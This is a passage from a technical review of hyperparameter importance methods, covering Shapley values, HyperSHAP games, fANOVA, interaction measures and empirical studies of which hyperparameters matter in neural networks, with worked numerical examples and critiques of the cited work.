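Shapley values remove the dependence on order by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. In the example above, the Shapley value is (−8 + 20)/2 = +6 for the learning rate and (10 − 18)/2 = −4 for the batch size, which add up to the gain of 2.

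For n hyperparameters, let v(S) be the value of a group S, such as the score after changing only the hyperparameters in that group. The Shapley value of hyperparameter i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that don't include i.

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to that group.

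Shapley values are the only way to divide the total that follows all four of these rules:

- The credits add up to the difference between changing everything and changing nothing (efficiency).
- Two hyperparameters that add the same amount to every group get the same credit (symmetry).
- A hyperparameter that adds nothing to any group gets zero (the dummy rule).
- If v is the sum of two measures, each credit is the sum of the credits for the two measures (linearity).

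Splitting every interaction equally among the hyperparameters involved gives the same result. However, a Shapley value may not match the effect of any change that a developer can make. In the example, lowering the learning rate has a Shapley value of 6 points, but the change itself either loses 8 points or gains 20, depending on the batch size. Shapley values also require v for all 2ⁿ groups, so eight changed hyperparameters need 256 evaluations instead of 36.

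### The HyperSHAP games

In HyperSHAP, Wever and colleagues use Shapley values with four definitions of v, which they call games. In the table, f(λ_S) is the score when the hyperparameters in S take their values from configuration λ and all others keep their defaults.

| Game | Value of a group S | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | f(λ*_S), where λ* is the tuned configuration | The score after making only the changes in S |
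| Sensitivity | Var f(λ_S), over random λ | How much the score varies when only S varies |
| Tunability | max f(λ_S), over all λ | The best score from tuning only S |
| Optimiser bias | f(o_S) − max f(λ_S), where o_S is the optimiser's choice when tuning S | How far the optimiser falls short of that best score |

Now suppose the default is the small batch with the high learning rate, which scores 70, and the optimiser finds the small batch with the low learning rate, which scores 90.

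| Hyperparameters in S | Ablation | Tunability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Learning rate | 90 | 90 |
| Batch size | 70 | 88 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

The batch size is the same in both configurations, so ablation attributes all 20 points to the learning rate. In the tunability game, tuning the learning rate alone gains 20 points and tuning the batch size alone gains 18, but tuning both gains only 20. The interaction is 20 − 20 − 18 = −18. A negative interaction means the two hyperparameters are partly redundant. The interaction is split equally between them, so the Shapley values are 20 − 9 = 11 for the learning rate and 18 − 9 = 9 for the batch size.

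These two values are easy to misread without knowing how the hyperparameters interact. If their effects added up, the Shapley values could also be 11 and 9, but tuning the learning rate alone would gain only 11 points. Here it gains all 20, so the developer doesn't need to tune the batch size.

Wever and colleagues found the same kind of negative interaction between the transformer's learning rate and momentum. Tunability ranked the two equally, although ablation attributed most of the improvement to the learning rate. They don't test why the two overlap, but it is probably because both control how far the network's parameters move. If successive adjustments point the same way, a momentum of m multiplies their total effect by about 1/(1 − m), so raising m from 0.9 to 0.95 is roughly like doubling the learning rate.

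In the sensitivity game, adding a hyperparameter to the group can lower the group's value, which can't happen in the tunability game. In the four-run example, with the default at 70, varying only the learning rate gives a variance of 100, varying only the batch size gives 81, and varying both gives 62. Wever and colleagues write that fANOVA implicitly relies on the sensitivity game and that its components are the game's main effects and interactions. This doesn't hold for the definition they give, which fixes the other hyperparameters at their defaults. In the example, that definition gives main effects of 100 and 81 and an interaction of −119, while fANOVA gives 9, 4 and 49. The two agree in general only if v averages over the other hyperparameters instead of fixing them.

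### Shapley effects

Shapley effects use that averaged version and divide variance instead of improvement. Aung and colleagues define v(S) as the variance of the marginal performance of group S, divided by the total variance. In the four-run example, v is 14.5% for the learning rate, 6.5% for the batch size and 100% for both together. Each hyperparameter's Shapley effect is its own share plus half of the 79% interaction, which gives 54% for the learning rate and 46% for the batch size.

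| Measure | Learning rate | Batch size | Interaction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, from 70 to 90 | 20 points | 0 points | 0 points | Which changes produced this gain? |
| Tunability, from 70 | 11 points | 9 points | −18 points, already divided | What can tuning add to this default? |
| fANOVA | 14.5% | 6.5% | 79% | What moves the score across the space, alone or jointly? |
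| Shapley effects | 54% | 46% | Already divided | How much of that variation goes to each hyperparameter if they split interactions equally? |

Shapley effects still add up to 100% when some combinations of hyperparameter values are impossible. Without the run that combines the small batch with the high learning rate, the fANOVA formulas gave shares that added up to only 79%. The Shapley effects for the same three runs are 34% for the learning rate and 66% for the batch size.

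Aung and colleagues computed Shapley effects for three networks: an image classifier, a network that predicts the motion of two masses on springs, and one that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For the income network, the effects on the outcomes were spread fairly evenly. The researchers took this as a sign that the task is not very sensitive to its hyperparameters. An even spread can't show that, because the effects add up to 100% whether accuracy varies by 3 points or by 50. The narrow range of accuracies, about 83% to 86%, is much better evidence of low sensitivity.

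Noise could also produce an even spread. Aung and colleagues trained each of the 288 income configurations only once. Noise in such a grid appears mostly as interactions among many hyperparameters, which Shapley effects divide equally. If the accuracies were pure noise, each hyperparameter with two values would get about 13% on average, and each with three values about 18%. The 10,000 random draws they used to estimate each average don't reduce this noise, because they all come from the same 288 runs.

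### Dependence on the default

Unlike variance shares, tunability depends on the default. The four possible defaults in the four-run example give these results, in points:

| Default | Score | Learning rate | Batch size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch, high rate | 70 | 11 | 9 | −18 |
| Large batch, low rate | 80 | 4 | 6 | −8 |
| Large batch, high rate | 88 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| Small batch, low rate | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

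The ranking changes between the first two rows, and in the third the interaction becomes positive because the two settings help only when changed together. A poor default also makes every hyperparameter look worth tuning. Wever and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline strongly influences the explanation, and they usually choose a standard default. They also describe averaging the ablation game over many baselines. Averaging is reasonable if the developer doesn't know where others will start, but someone deciding what to tune next should use their current configuration as the baseline.

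### The cost of finding the best score

In the tunability game, each group of hyperparameters needs its own search for the best score. Ten hyperparameters would require 1,024 tuning runs, so Wever and colleagues search a surrogate. They draw 10,000 random configurations once and reuse them for every group, resetting the hyperparameters outside the group to their defaults. An ablation game took between 5 seconds and 2 minutes. A tunability game took 6 minutes with seven hyperparameters and 15 minutes with four, because the surrogate's speed mattered more than the number of hyperparameters in those cases. With ten, it took up to 8.5 hours.

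Random search can also distort the interactions. A sample of 10,000 points covers one hyperparameter densely but ten very thinly, so the search is more likely to miss the best score for a large group, which makes the group's hyperparameters look more redundant than they are. On the other hand, picking the highest of many predictions favours configurations whose scores the surrogate overestimates. The developer can check for both problems by searching the large groups more thoroughly and training the few configurations with the best predictions.

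### Finding an optimiser's weaknesses

Suppose an optimiser never tunes the learning rate and starts from the default, which scores 70. When it may tune only the learning rate, it stays at 70, 20 points below the best score of 90. When it may tune only the batch size, it finds the best score, 88. When it may tune both, it reaches 88, 2 points below the best score of 90. The optimiser-bias game therefore gives the learning rate a main effect of −20, with an interaction of +18 because tuning the batch size makes up for most of the loss.

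Wever and colleagues tested the game on neural networks for tabular data with two deliberately flawed optimisers. They estimated the best possible score from the flawed optimiser's results and five random searches of 10,000 configurations each.

- One optimiser tuned every hyperparameter separately. Its main effects were small, but it had both positive and negative interactions, as expected of an optimiser that ignores combinations.
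- The other could not tune weight decay, the most important hyperparameter on that data set. Weight decay had a clear negative main effect and also appeared in interactions.

The game revealed both flaws, but they were large, and Wever and colleagues already knew where they were. A subtle weakness in a real optimiser would be harder to find, because the errors in the estimated best scores could be as large as the weakness.

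### Predicting importances for a new data set

All of these methods need runs, or a surrogate fitted to runs, on the data set in question. Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, try to predict importances before any tuning. Their method, MetaSHAP, draws on more than 9 million past runs, with about 4,000 configurations for each of 14 learning algorithms on 164 classification data sets. It has four steps:

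1. Describe the new data set by features such as its size, number of classes and the accuracy of very simple classifiers.
2. Find the past data sets with the most similar descriptions.
3. Fit surrogates to the past runs on those data sets.
4. Use SHAP, a standard method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs by Shapley values, to rank the hyperparameters and find the ranges where each has the most influence.

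Garouani and Barhrhouj tested MetaSHAP on six data sets with XGBoost, a tree-boosting program. They compared an ordinary Bayesian search of the whole space with a guided one that tuned only the two or three top-ranked hyperparameters within the suggested ranges, running each for 30 trials. On one data set, the guided search exceeded 97% accuracy on its first trial, while the ordinary search needed about 12 trials to reach a similar level. On another, the guided search settled near its best accuracy after 3 trials, compared with about 9 for the ordinary search. On the data set called cars, the guided search was ahead from the second trial, but the ordinary search overtook it around trial 24. Garouani and Barhrhouj suggest that the past data sets may not have been similar enough to cars.

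The results show that past runs can speed up the start of a search, but not that the importance ranking is responsible. The guided search also had narrower ranges, and good ranges alone might explain a strong first trial. A fairer comparison would give a third optimiser equally narrow ranges for hyperparameters chosen at random. Garouani and Barhrhouj also don't state whether they removed the six test data sets from the collection of past runs. If they didn't, the most similar past data set could have been the test data set itself. They leave deep neural networks to future work, where the main obstacle will probably be collecting thousands of runs on each of many data sets.

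## Measuring and reading interactions

Shapley values don't show whether there was any interaction to split, so a developer who wants to know which hyperparameters interact has to measure that separately. The available measures agree on the four-run example, apart from their units, but they can differ a lot with three hyperparameters.

### Five measures for a pair

In the four-run example, fANOVA's pair component is +7 or −7 points, which is 79% of the variance. Dick and Lonsway start from the share of variance that two hyperparameters explain together and subtract what each explains alone. They call the result interaction strength and set it to zero if it comes out negative:

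Ω = max(0, joint share − share of the first − share of the second)

In the four-run example this is 100% − 14.5% − 6.5% = 79%. On a complete grid, Ω always equals fANOVA's pair share.

The gap between a hyperparameter's total and first-order Sobol' indices also measures interaction. For the learning rate, this gap is 93.5% − 14.5%, again 79%. In a larger search space, however, the gap doesn't show which other hyperparameters are involved.

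HyperSHAP's games assign a value v to each group of changed hyperparameters. The Möbius interaction of a group is the part of its value that smaller groups don't explain. For a pair, it is

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

In an ablation from the large batch with the high learning rate (88) to the small batch with the low one (90), the interaction between batch size and learning rate is 90 − 80 − 70 + 88 = +28 points. With n hyperparameters there are 2ⁿ Möbius terms, which is too many to read. Wever and colleagues therefore summarise them with Shapley interactions, which add part of each larger interaction to the pairs inside it.

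Suppose three hyperparameters each have a right and a wrong value, and the score rises by 10 points only if all three are right. The default has all three wrong.

| Measure for one pair | Four-run example | Three hyperparameters | Has a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| fANOVA pair share | 79% | 14% | No |
| Interaction strength Ω | 79% | 14% | No |
| Total minus first-order index (one hyperparameter) | 79% | 43% | No |
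| Möbius interaction | +28 points | 0 points | Yes |
| Shapley interaction | +28 points | +5 points | Yes |

The pair's Möbius interaction is zero because the third hyperparameter stays at its default, which is wrong, so changing the other two has no effect. The Möbius method assigns all 10 points to the group of three. fANOVA averages over both values of the third hyperparameter, so some of the effect appears in the pair. The classic Shapley interaction averages the pair's interaction when the third hyperparameter is wrong (0) and when it is right (10). The 43% gap consists of two pairs and the group of three, at about 14% each.

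Wever and colleagues also describe the faithful Shapley interaction index, which sets the effects of single hyperparameters and pairs so that their sums match the group values as closely as possible. Here it gives each pair +5 points and each single hyperparameter −1.7. The total is right (15 − 5 = 10), but the predictions for groups of one or two are off by 1.7 points. The main effects are negative because the index has to describe a three-way interaction using pairs, not because any single change does harm.

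### What the sign means

A positive interaction means that two changes together gain more than the sum of their separate gains. A negative one means that they partly substitute for each other, as the learning rate and momentum do in the transformer. Garouani and Barhrhouj likewise interpret MetaSHAP's pairwise interactions as synergies or redundancies.

The sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. Starting from the configuration that scores 88, changing either setting alone loses 8 or 18 points, but changing both gains 2, so the interaction is +28. Starting from the small batch with the high learning rate, which scores 70, changing either setting alone gains 20 or 18 points, but changing both gains only 10, so the interaction is −28. The size is always 28, four times the fANOVA component of 7. A report that batch size and learning rate have a positive interaction is therefore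 incomplete unless it also gives the default and the configuration or range compared with it. The sign also flips if the score is a loss, where lower is better.

Variance shares have no sign because they are averages of squares. A developer who knows only the 79% figure can't tell which combinations do better than expected from their separate effects, and has to look at the component itself or at a plot.

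### Reading a two-way marginal plot

A two-way marginal plot shows the average score for every combination of two hyperparameters' values. The easiest way to read one is to fix one hyperparameter at a few values and compare the curves for the other:

- If the curves are parallel, there is no interaction.
- If one is steeper than another but they slope the same way, the size of the effect depends on the other hyperparameter, but the better value doesn't.
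- If they slope in opposite directions, the better value depends on the other hyperparameter too.

In Hutter and colleagues' plot for their topic-finding program, the forgetting-rate curve is much steeper for small batches than for large ones. In the four-run example, the two learning-rate lines slope in opposite directions.

The plot averages over all the other hyperparameters, so it can hide a three-way interaction. If the interaction between batch size and learning rate were +7 with one optimiser and −7 with another, the averaged lines would be parallel. Plotting each optimiser separately would reveal the interaction.

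When the scores come from a surrogate model, these graphs are usually called partial dependence plots. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* adds the surrogate's confidence bands to them and divides the search space into regions to get more reliable plots in the parts that matter. The regions can also help reveal interactions. If one region contained only small batches and another only large ones, the two learning-rate curves would slope in opposite directions, while a single plot would show only a loss of 6 points. However, the method chooses regions to make their plots reliable, so they may not separate the values that interact.

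The bands also don't directly show whether an interaction is real, because an interaction depends on four predictions at once. If each prediction in the four-run example had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combination 90 − 80 − 70 + 88 would have a standard deviation of 10. The 28-point interaction would then be fairly convincing, but a 10-point interaction would not. A surrogate's errors are usually correlated, so it is better to draw many plausible surfaces from a Gaussian process and calculate the interaction in each.

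### Interactions depend on how the settings are written

Let two hyperparameters, u and v, each be −1, 0 or 1, and let the score be −(u + v)².

| | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1.67 |
| u = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 |
| u = 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1.67 |

The mean is −1.33 and the variance is 2.22. The main effects of u and v each have a variance of 0.22, or 10% of the total. The remaining 80% is interaction, which comes from the term −2uv in the expansion −u² − v² − 2uv.

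If the developer describes the same nine runs by the sum s = u + v, the score is −s², so the main effect of s explains all the variation in the score and there is no interaction.

The four-run example can also be rewritten with "matched or not" and the learning rate as its two hyperparameters. A configuration is matched if it combines a small batch with a low learning rate or a large batch with a high one. Matched runs average 89 and unmatched runs 75. Matching now has a main effect of 79%, the learning rate keeps its 14.5%, and the interaction is only 6.5%. The interaction share therefore depends on both the network and the developer's choice of hyperparameters.

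In practice, products and ratios are the most likely cause. If the score depended only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, taking logarithms would turn the ratio into a difference, and the surface would look like the example with v as the negative logarithm of the batch size. The logarithmic scale alone would not remove the interaction, so the developer would also have to tune the ratio instead of the learning rate. The same approach might work for learning rate and momentum m if the developer tunes the learning rate divided by 1 − m.

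Rewriting settings also changes the search space. A rectangle of learning rates and batch sizes is no longer a rectangle when one axis is their ratio, so the new ranges may cause part of any change in the shares.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, suggest starting with a logarithmic scale for positive hyperparameters and a logit scale, log(x/(1 − x)), for those between 0 and 1. On the logit scale, the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is about as big as the step from 0.5 to 0.9. They report that sampling on the right scales helps a lot to reveal a simple surface.

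Transforming the score can also create or remove an interaction. Suppose two changes each cut the error to a quarter of its value, so that it falls from 64% to 16% with either change and to 4% with both. On the original scale, the interaction accounts for 15% of the variance, because the second change has less error left to remove. On a logarithmic scale, the effects add up exactly, so there is no interaction. But no transformation that keeps the runs in the same order can remove the interaction in the four-run example, because the low learning rate is better with a small batch and worse with a large one.

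### Which interactions require joint tuning

Two hyperparameters with a positive Ω don't always have to be tuned jointly, although Dick and Lonsway write that they do. Seed noise alone makes Ω positive. Even apart from noise, Ω is 80% in the example with −(u + v)², yet tuning one hyperparameter once is enough, because setting u = −v gives the best possible score for any value of v. In their appendix, they write more carefully that the best value of one hyperparameter may change when the other does, which is true here.

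If two hyperparameters have two values each and their interaction explains more than a third of the variance, the better value of at least one depends on the other. Let a and b be the sizes of the main effects and i the size of the interaction component, so a = 3, b = 2 and i = 7 in the four-run example. Up to an overall sign, the learning rate's effect is 2(a + i) with one batch size and 2(a − i) with the other, so its better value is the same for both only if i is no larger than a. Likewise, the better batch size is the same for both learning rates only if i is no larger than b. If both conditions hold, i² is at most a third of the total variance, a² + b² + i².

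A share above one third therefore means that the better value of at least one hyperparameter depends on the other. A smaller share doesn't rule this out. With a = 1, b = 10 and i = 2, the interaction explains only 4% of the variance, but the better learning rate still depends on the batch size. The developer should look at the table or plot before deciding.

### How common strong interactions are

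Pushak and Hoos (2022), in *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, studied complete grids of scores for a range of machine learning models, including neural networks. They first tested whether each surface has a single optimum:

1. Give every configuration a confidence interval for its loss.
2. Start at the best configuration and move to neighbours, changing one hyperparameter by one step at a time.
3. Check whether every other configuration is reachable by a path on which the loss never falls, using any values inside the intervals.
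4. If some configuration is unreachable, reject the idea of a single optimum.

The four-run example fails this test unless the intervals are wide. Any path from 90 to 88 has to pass through 80 or 70 and then improve again. With intervals of ±4 points, the true values of the 80 and 88 runs could both be 84, and the example would pass. Passing therefore means only that the data don't clearly show a second optimum.

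The full surfaces that Pushak and Hoos studied had a single optimum or nearly so. None was convex (bowl-shaped), although most slices through the optimum along a single hyperparameter looked convex. Pushak and Hoos also tested how much the slope along one hyperparameter depends on the others, and found that in most cases only a few hyperparameters interact strongly, especially near good configurations.

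Their most practical test tuned each hyperparameter once, in random order, while keeping the others fixed. On every full surface, the result was statistically tied with the best configuration. In the four-run example, the same procedure reaches the best run for only half of the eight combinations of starting point and order, so its success on real surfaces is good evidence that such traps are rare or small. It is weaker evidence that interactions are rare, because the procedure also succeeds on −(u + v)², where u and v interact. If the scores are noisy, results as different as 88 and 90 could also be statistically tied.

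Dick and Lonsway's grids look much rougher. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on a small wine data set, 35% of all configurations were local optima. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of a local optimum. Dick and Lonsway used single scores without confidence intervals, and their formal definition also counts ties. Two of the classifier's hyperparameters mainly affect how fast it finds neighbours, so there must be many ties. Pushak and Hoos's approach seems more informative for tuning, because developers needn't worry about optima that differ only by noise.

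Neither result establishes what happens in large neural networks. Pushak and Hoos note that as a network grows, test error can fall, rise to a narrow peak, and then fall again, and that a coarse grid could miss the peak. They also describe earlier work on image networks in which responses were smoothest for training hyperparameters and most rugged for changes to the network's structure.

When Hutter and colleagues capped scores at the top 25%, the share due to pairwise interactions rose in 10 of 16 combinations of solver and benchmark and fell in 5. For CPLEX on one benchmark, it rose from 6% to 33%. These results seem to contradict the finding that interactions weaken near good configurations, but the shares are of a smaller total, so an interaction can shrink in absolute terms while its share grows. The cap itself can also create interaction. In addition, the solvers work on combinatorial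 problems and don't train models.

### How many hyperparameters interact at once

Wever and colleagues found many interactions among three or more hyperparameters, but the terms for up to three of them reproduced the values of all groups almost perfectly (R² close to 1). How informative this result is depends on the number of hyperparameters.

| Hyperparameters | Terms for up to three | All terms |
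|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 15 |
| 7 | 63 | 127 |
| 10 | 175 | 1,023 |

With four hyperparameters, a near-perfect fit is almost guaranteed because only one term is missing, whereas such a fit with ten would be a real simplification. Their benchmarks included search spaces of about all three sizes. The R² also gives less weight to errors on each medium-sized group than to errors on the smallest and largest ones. Still, the result fits the evidence from Pushak and Hoos and suggests looking at pairs and triples before larger groups.

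Lourie and colleagues provide a possible reason for this. They propose that near the best configuration x*, the expected loss is approximately quadratic:

g(x) ≈ y* + ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*)

Here y* is the best possible expected loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries describe how sharply the loss rises along each hyperparameter, and its off-diagonal entries are the pairwise interactions. A quadratic has no terms with three different hyperparameters, so all interactions are between pairs wherever this approximation holds. Switching to coordinates along the axes of the bowl would remove the pairwise interactions too, but each new coordinate might be an awkward mixture of learning rate, dropout and weight decay.

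Lourie and colleagues define the effective number of hyperparameters as the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. For the loss (u + v)², this number is 1, because the loss stays constant along the line u = −v. Unlike an interaction share, it stays the same if the developer replaces u and v with their sum and difference.

The effective number, d, also determines how fast random search improves. Without noise, the chance that a random configuration has a loss below y is proportional to (y − y*)^(d/2), where y* is the best loss. Halving the remaining gap to y* therefore takes about 1.4 times as many trials if d is 1, twice as many if d is 2, and eight times as many if d is 6.

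To test this, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: a small language model with 33 million parameters, a pretrained language model adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and an image classifier. They tuned five to eight hyperparameters. In all three settings, the best scores closely followed the distribution that a quadratic surface with normally distributed noise would produce. The region where this distribution fit covered between a third and a half of the search space. They also retrained eight configurations of the image classifier 128 times each and found that the noise was larger for bad configurations but roughly constant among good ones.

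This is the best evidence so far that the useful part of a neural network's search space can be simple, but it is indirect. Lourie and colleagues fitted the distribution of scores, not the surface, and judged by eye where the simple region begins. Different surfaces can give the same distribution. For example, if the loss rose in proportion to the distance from the optimum instead of its square, three hyperparameters would produce the distribution expected from six. The distribution also can't show which hyperparameters interact, since a bowl aligned with the original axes and a tilted one can have the same rank.

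To find the interacting pairs, a developer could fit a quadratic directly to the good runs. With six numerical hyperparameters, the quadratic has 28 coefficients, 15 of them for pairs. Roughly 33 to 50 of 100 random runs would fall in the simple region, barely enough for a stable fit.

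## What the analyses have found in neural networks

Much of the evidence on which hyperparameters matter in neural networks dates from 2015 to 2024 and comes from networks that are small by present standards. The best values found in these networks are out of date as tuning advice. The importance rankings are still worth comparing because some recur across very different networks, while others change with the data, the search ranges or the method.

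### Learning rate, momentum and training length

One early study concerned LSTMs, networks that process sequences such as speech one step at a time and can store information between steps. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, trained 5,400 of them. They tried nine versions of the network on speech, handwriting and music data, with 200 random configurations for each of the 27 combinations. A run took 24 hours on average, so the whole study used almost 15 years of processor time. They varied four main hyperparameters:

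- the learning rate, from 0.000001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale
- the number of units per hidden layer, from 20 to 200
- momentum, from 0 to 0.99
- the amount of random noise added to the inputs

According to fANOVA, the learning rate explained more than two thirds of the variance in test performance on all three data sets. The size of the hidden layer came second and input noise third, while momentum explained less than 1%.

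The size of the learning rate's share depends heavily on the range sampled. That range covered a factor of 10,000, while good learning rates covered at most a factor of 100, so at least half of the sampled rates were worse. On the handwriting and music data, the rates that combined good performance with short training were above the range, and Greff and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included higher values.

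Greff and colleagues were surprised that momentum explained so little of the variance in performance. They mention one possible reason, which is that they had multiplied every learning rate by 1 − m, where m is the momentum. This roughly cancels momentum's effect on how far the parameters move. In the HyperSHAP analysis of a transformer, learning rate and momentum were partly redundant, which fits this explanation.

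Sharma, van Rijn and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperparameter Importance for Image Classification by Residual Neural Networks*, found that momentum, the learning rate and weight decay were generally among the most important hyperparameters. Residual networks have shortcut connections that skip some layers. The team trained an 18-layer residual network on ten image data sets, with 200 random configurations of twelve hyperparameters for each. They sampled momentum from 0 to 1 and describe no rescaling, so a high momentum could multiply the effective learning rate by 100 or more. Momentum may therefore have mattered more here than in the LSTMs because the two teams defined the learning rate differently, not because the networks differ.

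The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, ranked only fifth by variance in the residual networks. When Sharma and colleagues instead ranked the hyperparameters by the gap between their best and worst marginal performance, epochs rose to second, behind the learning rate. Accuracy levels off after enough epochs, so a range that goes up to 200 contains many equally good values, which lower the variance but don't change the gap. The gap is also an imperfect measure, because a single terrible value is enough to make it large.

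Data augmentation, such as flipping the training images, ranked near the bottom in importance. Sharma and colleagues suspected that it helps mainly networks that are already good, which an analysis of the whole space would miss. TrivialAugment, an augmentation method, rose in importance when Watanabe and colleagues analyzed good configurations, which supports this.

### A few failures can shrink every main effect

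In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained a network with two hidden layers on four regression data sets. They trained it in all 62,208 configurations of nine hyperparameters, with four seeds for each, and did not use a surrogate model. The learning rate ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1.

Klein and Hutter discuss one data set in detail, which concerns protein structure. The learning rate had the largest share of the variance, but the shares of all single hyperparameters and pairs were very small. Klein and Hutter attribute this to a few configurations with extremely high errors, which occurred only when several hyperparameters had particular values at the same time.

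To see how strong this effect can be, suppose one configuration in a grid of N has a very large error and all the others are equally good. The main effect of a hyperparameter with k values then explains (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance. In a grid of this size and shape, all nine main effects together would explain 25/62,207, or 0.04%. The other 99.96% would count as interaction, although the only practical lesson is to avoid one configuration.

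When Klein and Hutter analysed only the best 10% or 1% of configurations, other hyperparameters became important too. They also started from the best configuration for the protein data and changed one setting at a time. These are five of the ten changes:

| Change | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Activation function in layer 1, ReLU to tanh | 40% |
| Activation function in layer 2, ReLU to tanh | 34% |
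| Dropout in layer 1, from 0 to 0.3 | 7% |
| Learning rate, from 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.7% |
| Batch size, from 8 to 16 | 0.4% |

The learning rate may still matter a good deal near the optimum, because doubling it is a small step in a range that goes up to 0.1, whereas the activation function had only one alternative. The best learning rate on all four data sets was 0.0005, the lowest in the grid, so even lower rates might have worked better.

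Which hyperparameter ranks as most important can depend on the method of analysis. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* applied two methods to the same collection of networks for tabular data. To the researchers' surprise, fANOVA ranked the number of layers first, ahead of the learning rate and weight decay. Varying one hyperparameter at a time around the best configuration put the learning rate first. The paper's explanation is that a bad learning rate damages a good network more than a different number of layers does.

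### When the optimiser is also a choice

In every study above whose training algorithm is known, the researchers fixed it in advance. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, made it one of the hyperparameters. They also used a different measure of importance, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares a hyperparameter's values in the best 10% of runs with its values in all runs. Like the PED-ANOVA formula, the HSIC formula multiplies the squared fraction of good runs by a distance between the two distributions, but it calculates that distance from the similarity between pairs of values.

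They trained 1,000 random configurations for each of three tasks and 10,000 for a small test problem, the Runge function. These hyperparameters had the highest scores:

| Task | Type of network | Most important hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | Activation function, optimiser, batch size, loss function |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | Pooling type, optimiser, activation function, learning rate, kernel size |
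| Bateman equations, from physics | Fully connected | Learning rate, optimiser, activation function, number of layers |
| Runge function | Fully connected | Optimiser, activation function, loss function, number of layers |

The learning rate ranks first on only one of the four tasks, while the optimiser and activation function rank near the top on all of them. The learning rate may still have mattered on the other three. A rate that suits one optimiser can be wrong for another, and a score for the learning rate alone misses much of this joint effect.

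Some of the activation function's importance comes from one bad option, the sigmoid function. Novello and colleagues found that the activation function was the main cause of the worst 10% of the CIFAR-10 runs. Most of those networks used sigmoid, while none of the best 10% did. A developer who already avoids sigmoid would probably find the activation function less important.

Network size mattered little on MNIST. The best networks had 10 layers and reached 98.82% accuracy, but one with 4 layers of 340 units reached 98.70%. The smallest width in the search space was 128 units, so this may not hold for much narrower networks. On CIFAR-10, the number of layers had the lowest importance, but Novello and colleagues suspect that some deep networks ran out of memory or took too long to finish. If so, some results for the deepest networks are missing.

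They used the rankings to build smaller networks, setting unimportant size hyperparameters to low values and tuning the rest. On MNIST, this gave 98.42% accuracy with about 151,000 parameters, while an ordinary Bayesian search reached the same accuracy with networks of up to 10 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the version that aimed for both speed and accuracy lost some accuracy, averaging 79.3% compared with 82.7% for the ordinary search.

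In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the developer also has to choose the reward. *Learning to Design RNA* (2018) reports an fANOVA of an agent that learns to design RNA molecules. The four most important hyperparameters were the learning rate, the strength of a term that keeps the agent's choices varied, an exponent in the reward formula, and the number of units in the fully connected layers. The runs came from an optimiser whose developers warn that fANOVA's averages may not describe the best configurations, especially if the good region is small.

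### The same network on different data

Most studies differ from one another in the network, the ranges and the data all at once, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape*, Hudson, van den Hoogen and Atzmueller (2024) kept the network and ranges the same and changed only the data. They tested the same grid of 12,960 configurations on seven data sets, using a convolutional network that detects damaged machine bearings from recorded vibrations. The grid covered only the network's structure, not the learning rate.

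They report the average accuracy for every value of every hyperparameter. The table below shows the gap between the best and worst of these averages, in percentage points, for the three hyperparameters they had found most important in earlier work. Kernel size is the number of consecutive measurements that a filter covers at once.

| Data set | Kernel size, layer 1 | Number of filters, layer 1 | Number of filters, layers 3–5 |
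|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| SEU | 34 | 9 | 8 |
| Paderborn | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| UOC | 26 | 38 | 19 |
| MFPT | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| XJTU | 11 | 9 | 43 |
| Gearbox | 1 | 7 | 39 |

Each of the three has the largest gap on at least two data sets, counting the tie on Paderborn. Every average covers at least 2,160 configurations, so random seeds can't explain differences this large. The network and the grid are the same throughout, so the data must be the cause.

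The best values also differ between datasets. On CWRU, average accuracy rises from 25% with the narrowest kernels to 69% with the widest, while on SEU it falls from 87% to 53%. Kernel size is important on both datasets, but the best value on CWRU is the worst on SEU.

Finding that kernel width is important did not explain why wide kernels work better. Earlier researchers had suggested that they filter out high-frequency noise. Hudson and colleagues tested this by removing the high frequencies from the CWRU data before training. Wide kernels remained better until the filter removed nearly everything above about 100 Hz, so the explanation is probably wrong. Lowering the sampling rate from 48 kHz to 3 kHz didn't make narrow kernels better either.

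They also tried 100 random configurations of an LSTM and 100 of a transformer on the same seven data sets, again varying only the structure. On CWRU, the transformer's accuracy ranged from 8% to 100%. They didn't calculate hyperparameter importance for these networks, but the range shows that structural settings alone can make training fail.

Rankings of hyperparameter importance can even change while one network is learning. In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to the earlier data. In *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios*, Semola, Hurtado and colleagues (2024) found that the set of important hyperparameters changed from task to task. Before running the experiments, they had registered the opposite prediction, that the same few would matter for every task in a sequence. The learning rate was most important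 in most settings, but on CORe50, a collection of images of everyday objects, dropout usually came first and the learning rate second.

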